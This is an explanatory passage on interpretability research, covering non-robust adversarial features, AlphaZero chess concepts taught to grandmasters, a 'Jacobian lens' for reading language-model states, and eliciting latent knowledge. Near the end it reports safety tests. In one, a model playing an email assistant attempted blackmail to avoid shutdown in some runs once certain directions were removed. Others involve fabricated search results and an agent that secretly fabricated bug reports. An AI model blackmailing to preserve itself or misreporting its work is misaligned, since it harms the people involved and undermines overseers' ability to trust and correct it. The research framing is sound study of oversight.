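Adversarial examples, the pictures that a network mislabels because of changes people barely notice, look like plain mistakes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them exploit features that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the label *y* is −1 or +1, a feature is useful when

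average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0

A feature is robustly useful when its average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to every picture. If a feature averages 0.8 and the permitted changes can lower that by 0.3, it is robust because its average is still 0.5. If another feature averages 0.5 and the changes can lower that by 0.9, to −0.4, it is non-robust. It helps on ordinary pictures, but an adversary can make it point to the wrong answer. Ordinary training rewards both features because both lower the loss.

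To find out whether non-robust features are really useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were almost the only guide to the labels:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose another label, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until a trained network classifies the picture as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the picture "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
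4. Train a new network on these pictures, then test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong label for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The changes may have added a little visible evidence for the new labels, and Goh found in 2019 that this could account for a small part of the accuracy in the second row. It is much less likely to explain the third row. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats, so learning from the animals' appearance should have lowered its score.

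People can't name these patterns or recognise them in a picture, but they can check them in bulk by measuring how well a network trained on them performs.

Not every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that can't be used to train a new network to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how useful non-robust features are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

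The patterns may also be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small but highly predictive details that people also see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If this hypothesis is right, people fail to recognise these features partly because the network has mixed them with other things.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters partly learned

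Some illegible features may become legible with study. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and plays at a superhuman level. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and it searches through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked in the network for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

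They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search had chosen with ones it had rejected. They then looked for a direction in activation space, with as few nonzero entries as possible, along which the chosen continuation scored higher at every step. Two filters shortened the list of candidates:

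- *Teachability.* An earlier version of AlphaZero, which seldom chose the same moves in these positions, trained on examples of the concept. A concept passed if this student then improved on new examples, and improved more than it did after training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- *Novelty.* A concept passed if directions typical of AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions typical of human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

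Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or verbal explanations. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages and the number of puzzles each grandmaster saw.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
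|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers to 24, out of 52. This is encouraging, since players at this level have little left to learn from ordinary training. But the numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have picked up AlphaZero's general style without learning the particular concepts. The experiment with the student network included a comparison with random positions to rule this out, but the one with the grandmasters did not.

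One puzzle gives an idea of what they were learning. AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which it would soon have to retreat, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, this let White give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" on seeing the solution. Provoking a pawn move and giving up a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination has no name, and players usually give up a queen for an immediate gain. This grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept and two of the last four.

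Chess makes checking unusually easy. Kim, who worked on the study, points out that chess has clear winners and reliable ratings, whereas good doctors disagree with each other. The study also provides little evidence about the concepts that failed the filters. Some were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, but others may have been useful and too hard for the student to learn.

### What a language model can put into words

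A language model's features might seem more legible, because the model produces language. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, reports how much of a model's internal state corresponds to words it is ready to output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is a shorter introduction.

The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would change the model's final layer, at that point in the text or later, and averaged this over a thousand texts. Apart from a rescaling step, the result gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

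word scores = W · J · *h*

Here *h* is the list of activations, J is the matrix of average effects, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into word scores. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. Each row of W · J is a direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to say a particular word. They could then split any activations into a sum of a few word directions, usually no more than 25, and a remainder. The word directions together never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

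This small part mattered a lot when the model had to work something out in steps. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to think of a spider first, and "spider" appeared in the lens. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They then took 90 questions of this kind, estimated the model's whole representation of the unspoken concept and swapped its two parts separately:

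| Part swapped | Share of the representation's variance | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Word part | About 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | About 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word part held fixed | About 85–90% | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the word part in later layers.

Other tasks relied on information that the lens didn't show. When the model continued a passage whose lines had a certain width, it broke its own lines in about the right places, so it must have been tracking their length. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping all the forties for sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. The model answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

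The lens mainly finds concepts that are single items in the model's vocabulary, and can miss others that people can name, such as line length. So the remaining 90% of the model is not necessarily illegible. When the researchers examined features found by a sparse autoencoder, those outside the word part were mostly syntax and other low-level bookkeeping. The experiments on easy and hard features also showed that share of variance is a poor guide to importance.

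### Containing a feature without isolating it

An illegible feature can help encode a feature developers care about without isolating it. Suppose that, in the two-property example, *a* indicates whether there is a fracture, *b* indicates which of two scanners took the picture, and a layer stores the pair (*b*, *ab*).

Someone who examines the numbers separately will soon label the first one "scanner". The second is +1 for fractures on one scanner and for healthy bones on the other, so a radiologist would see no pattern in it. Neither number alone gives any information about fractures, but together they determine whether the bone is fractured, because *b* × *ab* = *a*.

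The second number alone doesn't show whether there is a fracture, just as the word "horse" doesn't tell you the animal's colour, but here the same layer contains the missing information. A developer who inspects the features one at a time and finds none that represents the fracture therefore can't conclude that the layer has lost it.

Real features may combine in similar ways. If the hypothesis about noses and whiskers is right, a non-robust feature partly consists of something people would recognise on its own. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's concept in the bishop puzzle was related to the human concepts of space and recapturing pieces, but a grandmaster could not have worked out what to play from either label.

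### Explanations that exclude and explanations with a remainder

An explanation of a network is also an abstraction, because it describes some of what the network does and omits the rest. Researchers who have labelled part of a layer can treat the unlabelled part in two ways.

One way to test the claim that the labelled part of a network is enough is to set the unlabelled part to zero and run the rest. Suppose a later layer multiplies *b* by *ab* to report fractures. With the unlabelled number set to zero, the output is 0 for every patient, which correctly shows that something important is missing. Because the test's score is an average, it can miss rare features. Setting a number to zero can also mislead. If an unlabelled number normally stays close to 5, changing it to 0 may disrupt the network even if the number carries no information. Replacing the number with its average avoids this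 problem, but still removes everything about it that differs between inputs.

Alternatively, researchers can leave the unlabelled part as it is and treat it as an unexplained remainder. The network then behaves exactly as before, whatever the labels are, so its good behaviour is no evidence for them. An explanation with no labels would do equally well, since the whole network would be in the remainder. In the example, the fracture detector would still work perfectly, but the researchers would have only one label for it, "scanner".

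A remainder can also contain a second copy of a labelled feature. When the Anthropic researchers gave the model a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens. They swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. It was getting the language from somewhere else, though someone who had tried only the continuation might have concluded that it doesn't use the language of the text.

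A better approach is to change each part while holding the other fixed, as in the experiment with 90 questions. This measures how much each part contributes, although it doesn't identify what the remainder contains.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This seems right for complete explanations. But a partial explanation that is presented as incomplete can still be true, just as "Cujo is a dog" is true but leaves things out. It becomes false if someone treats the labelled part as the whole.

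That mistake is easy to make when an explanation looks sensible. Kim describes a 2018 test of methods that highlight the pixels supposedly important to a network's decision. When researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, the highlighted pictures looked almost the same, so the explanations people had found meaningful depended very little on what the network had learned.

### An argument for relying on implicit features

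If a network's abstraction leaves a feature unspecified without excluding it, a developer might hope to recover the feature when it matters. The reasoning could go like this, where a reader is any procedure that reports a feature from a network's activations:

1. The network's abstraction excludes nothing relevant.
2. Whatever is implicit in it, some reader can recover.
3. Developers can find that reader and check it.
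4. Therefore, developers can rely on the feature.

The first premise is false for many networks, since training doesn't favor keeping what the task doesn't need. Even a network with a very broad task may lack the relevant feature. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, an online essay, illustrates this with trees. To predict what people will write, it helps to model the test they use to decide whether something is a tree. A good fake can fool that test. People write what they believe, so whether the object really is a tree is much less useful for this prediction. The difference is more useful for predicting future camera images, since a plastic tree won't grow.

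The second premise is false if "implicit" has Aquinas's sense, in which a horse's colour is implicit in the concept "horse". If "implicit" means that the activations determine the feature, the premise is true, but it guarantees only that some function can compute the feature from the activations, and that function may be impractical to run.

The essay describes a person in a room with a computer that simulates a scene molecule by molecule. The person knows exactly what a tree is, but still has to work out which molecules form one. The essay also discusses a more hopeful argument by Collin Burns, who has worked on finding truth in language models. Burns argues that a list of correct answers to questions people can't yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would distinguish the truth from what people believe. So a fairly short description of the right reader exists, even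 though nobody has the list. The essay's objection is that a short description can still be very hard to turn into a working reader.

For some features, there may be no definite answer to recover. Suppose "really a tree" means whatever people would call a tree after studying biology for as long as they liked. They might never settle on an answer, or different lines of study might lead them to different answers.

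### Eliciting latent knowledge

The third premise faces a problem that Christiano and colleagues described in 2021 and called eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises it as extracting what a model knows when its outputs give people incomplete information.

Suppose the hospital trains a reader to report fractures from its network's activations and uses radiologists' judgments as labels. Two very different readers could result. A direct translator reports what the network represents. A human simulator reports what a radiologist would conclude from the scan. In this example, the network represents every fracture correctly:

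| Patient | Network represents | Radiologist concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fracture | Fracture | Fracture | Fracture | Fracture |
| Healthy bone | No fracture | No fracture | No fracture | No fracture |
| Fracture that people can't see | Fracture | No fracture | Fracture | No fracture |

The readers agree on the first two patients. On the third, the label is wrong, so training penalises the direct translator for being right. The hospital could use only cases where the radiologists are certain to be correct, but then both readers would get perfect scores. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would a held-out test, because its labels would come from the same people.

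If both readers fit the data equally well, the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. The essay on human abstractions is fairly pessimistic about very capable networks, because they may represent the world so differently from people that translation is difficult. A human simulator needs only a model of human judgment, which a network trained on human text may already have. The essay's main hope is that some abstractions are universal enough to make translation easier to learn than simulation. This is the convergence hypothesis again, for which the evidence is mixed.

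Radiologists' labels can turn an omission into a denial, as the hospital's reporting software could. If radiologists can choose between "fracture", "no fracture" and "can't tell", the simulator will answer "can't tell" in cases like those where they did. But it still won't report the hidden fracture, and it will repeat errors that the radiologists don't know they are making.

### Proposed answers and tests

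Some proposals avoid human labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites a 2022 study in which Burns and colleagues found directions related to truth by looking for ones that give a statement and its negation opposite answers. This avoids copying labellers' errors directly, but a person's beliefs are usually consistent in the same way, so consistency alone doesn't distinguish truth from what a person believes. The paper also cites 2022 evidence from Kadavath and colleagues that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that larger models do this better. Both results suggest that models have knowledge that their answers don't always reflect.

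*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a different use of human judgment. During training, the model learns to respond under evaluators of varying quality. In deployment, developers ask it to respond as though the evaluator were ideal. This could work if the model learns what better evaluators have in common. Developers can test this by leaving their best evaluator out of training and checking whether the model predicts that evaluator's judgments. They can't test the step to an ideal evaluator this way, and the model might instead learn to imitate a very careful person.

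Another suggestion is to let the model act in the world. One commenter on the essay expected that if people rewarded a model for completing real tasks, it would have to learn how human concepts correspond to real things. The reply was that the person giving the reward could still be fooled, for instance by a papier-mâché tree.

The Jacobian lens reads a model's internal states without having been trained on judgments about what is true. In one test, an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results. The model's answer left them out without explanation, but "fake" and "injection" appeared in the lens while the model processed them. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed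 the directions for words of this kind, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so the lens had found something that affected the model's behaviour.

These results are promising, but the researchers set up each situation and knew the truth, so the results can't show what the lens would reveal about something no person could check. The researchers also don't claim that all strategic reasoning appears in the lens, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not.

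The same study tested whether changing what a model would say also changes what it does. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on reports about software bugs that an agent had secretly fabricated. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22. This suggests that the model uses some of the same representations for what it is prepared to say and for how it acts, which is a reason to take its reports more seriously. But the training taught the model what to say, so it is less clear that such training would bring out knowledge the trainers lacked.

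Developers can also try to reduce the number of features that people can't check. Kim tries to do this by teaching people more, as with the grandmasters. Ilyas and colleagues suggest building human preferences into training, so that the network relies less on patterns people can't perceive. In one experiment, they altered training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network that resisted adversarial changes. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a much more robust network. But such a network may ignore patterns that predict the answer, including ones that would have revealed a fracture no radiologist could see.

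The hospital's most useful test is probably to wait until surgery or a later scan settles some of the cases that radiologists got wrong. If the reader agrees with the later findings in those cases, that is good evidence that it is not a human simulator. The evidence is weaker for fractures that never come to light, since they may differ from those that do.

Even if the hospital finds a direct translator, the fourth step of the argument doesn't follow, because a direct translator reports what the network represents, and the network can be wrong about the patient.
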